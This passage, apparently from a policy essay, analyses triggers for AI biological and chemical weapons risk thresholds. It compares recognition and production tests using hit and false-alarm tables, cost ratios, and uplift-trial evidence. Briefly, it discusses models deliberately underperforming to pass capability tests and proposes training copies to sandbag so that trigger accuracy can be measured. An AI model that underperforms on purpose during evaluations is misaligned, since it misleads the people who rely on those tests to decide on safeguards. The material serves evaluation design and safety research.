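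In Zhang and colleagues' computer-only study, novices gained much more. Those with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for those without and 22% for experts. On a long virology design task, novices with models did no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58). These results fit the idea that novices gain more on recognition tests than on production, but the evidence is weak because all the participants had received the key scientific paper, the testers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused. On part of another long task, which involved programming, novices with models scored 0.78 and those without scored 0.17.

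Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern different users, so they might reasonably have different triggers. CB-1 covers people with basic training, who need plans that work without an expert fixing them. At CB-2, the model substitutes for a leading specialist. Part of a specialist's value may be in rejecting bad ideas, which would make recognition more relevant to CB-2 than to CB-1.

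Combining models can reduce the difference between the two kinds of user. A novice could have a freely available model write many plans and a better one choose among them. If one plan in eleven works, the second model raises the novice's chances of picking a working one, just as it does the specialist's. Testing each model's own plans would understate what the pair can do.

### The trigger as a diagnostic test

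Choosing a trigger means accepting some mix of misses and false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous. A recognition trigger catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. A production trigger catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%. (Medical tests A and B, compared earlier, had the same rates.) For 1,000 models, the possible rules give these results:

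| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard no model | 100 | 0 |
| Production trigger | 20 | 90 |
| Recognition trigger | 5 | 270 |
| Both in order, with independent errors | 24 | 27 |
| Guard every model | 0 | 900 |

As with those medical tests, the more lenient trigger adds 12 false alarms for each miss it avoids, so recognition is the better single trigger only if a miss costs more than 12 times as much as a false alarm. In general, if π is the share of models that are dangerous, the cost ratio has to exceed

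[(1 − π)/π] × (difference in false-alarm rates)/(difference in hit rates),

which here is 9 × 0.20/0.15 = 12.

A miss that could lead to a pandemic is not necessarily far worse than 12 false alarms, because a miss should be judged by the *expected* harm that the safeguards would have prevented. That depends partly on how likely someone is to try to misuse the model and how likely the safeguards would be to stop them. A false alarm also does harm, because the safeguards block some research.

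If the ratio is very high, testing stops being useful. Guarding every model avoids the recognition trigger's last 5 misses and adds 630 false alarms, so it is the best rule once a miss costs more than 126 times as much as a false alarm. Both break-even points depend heavily on how common dangerous models are:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Recognition beats production above | Guarding every model beats recognition above |
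|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 | 1,386 |
| 10% | 12 | 126 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 33 |

A developer who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the production trigger if 1% of models are dangerous, the recognition trigger if 10% are, and no test at all if 30% are.

The two-stage rule flags a model only if both tests flag it. If the tests' errors are independent, the rule catches 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of harmless ones. In that case, it does better than the production trigger unless a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than the recognition trigger unless a miss is more than about 13 times as bad.

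The two tests are unlikely to be independent, however, because they measure related abilities and a model that fails on purpose could fail both. At the other extreme, if every model that the production test would flag also passes the recognition screen, the two-stage rule gives the same verdicts as the production trigger alone, with 20 misses and 90 false alarms, but only 365 of the 1,000 models need a production test. The closer production comes to requiring recognition, the less the rule changes which models are flagged and the more its benefit is limited to saving money.

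### Why the error rates are unknown

No developer can fill in these tables with real figures, partly because there are too few models to test. Measuring a hit rate of 95% to within five percentage points takes about 73 dangerous models, and if one model in ten is dangerous, testers would have to examine about 730 to find them. There are only a few dozen leading models, and many are successive versions of one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Even if a trigger had caught ten dangerous models out of ten, its true hit rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

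The larger problem is that nobody knows which models belong in which group. A surgeon can send a tumor to a laboratory and learn whether the scan was right. The equivalent test for a model would be to see whether people can cause a catastrophe with it. A lack of attacks doesn't prove a model is harmless, since perhaps nobody capable has tried. Triggering the threshold also affects the outcome, as in van Amsterdam and colleagues' medical example. If a developer heavily guards a flagged model and nothing happens, the safeguards may have worked or the alarm may have been false.

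Trials with harmless or written tasks come closest to a confirmed outcome, but they are few and mostly small. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and the others range from 15 teams to 100 people. Results for a single model also vary. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift ratio of 2.1 for planning to acquire a biological weapon. Later reports gave ratios for the same model of 1.5 on that kind of task and 1.32 on another. A threshold of 2 would have flagged the model on only the first of these three results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial with only 20 participants and one significant outlier, and warns that individual submissions can substantially affect the group averages.

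Theory can show how misses arise without supplying the rates. Bova and colleagues place danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate k at each level. If a model lies a distance L above the threshold and k is constant, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is exp(−kL). With k = 0.5 and L = 5, it is 8%. If the developer has few tests for higher levels, so that k falls to 0.1 after the first unit, the chance of a miss rises to

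exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 41%.

Developers therefore need tests both near the threshold and well above it. But Bova and colleagues chose their rates for illustration and say real rates are hard to quantify. Their model also assumes no false alarms, so it can't help anyone choose between the two triggers.

Developers could get some of the missing evidence by testing copies of a model whose abilities they already know. They could train several copies in a harmless skill that resembles the dangerous one, leave other copies untrained in it, and teach some of the trained copies to refuse or underperform. Running both triggers on all the copies would measure the hit and false-alarm rates for the harmless skill, and show how often the two triggers make the same mistakes. The rates for the dangerous skill might differ, but these measurements would be a better starting point than the 95% and 30%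 assumed above.
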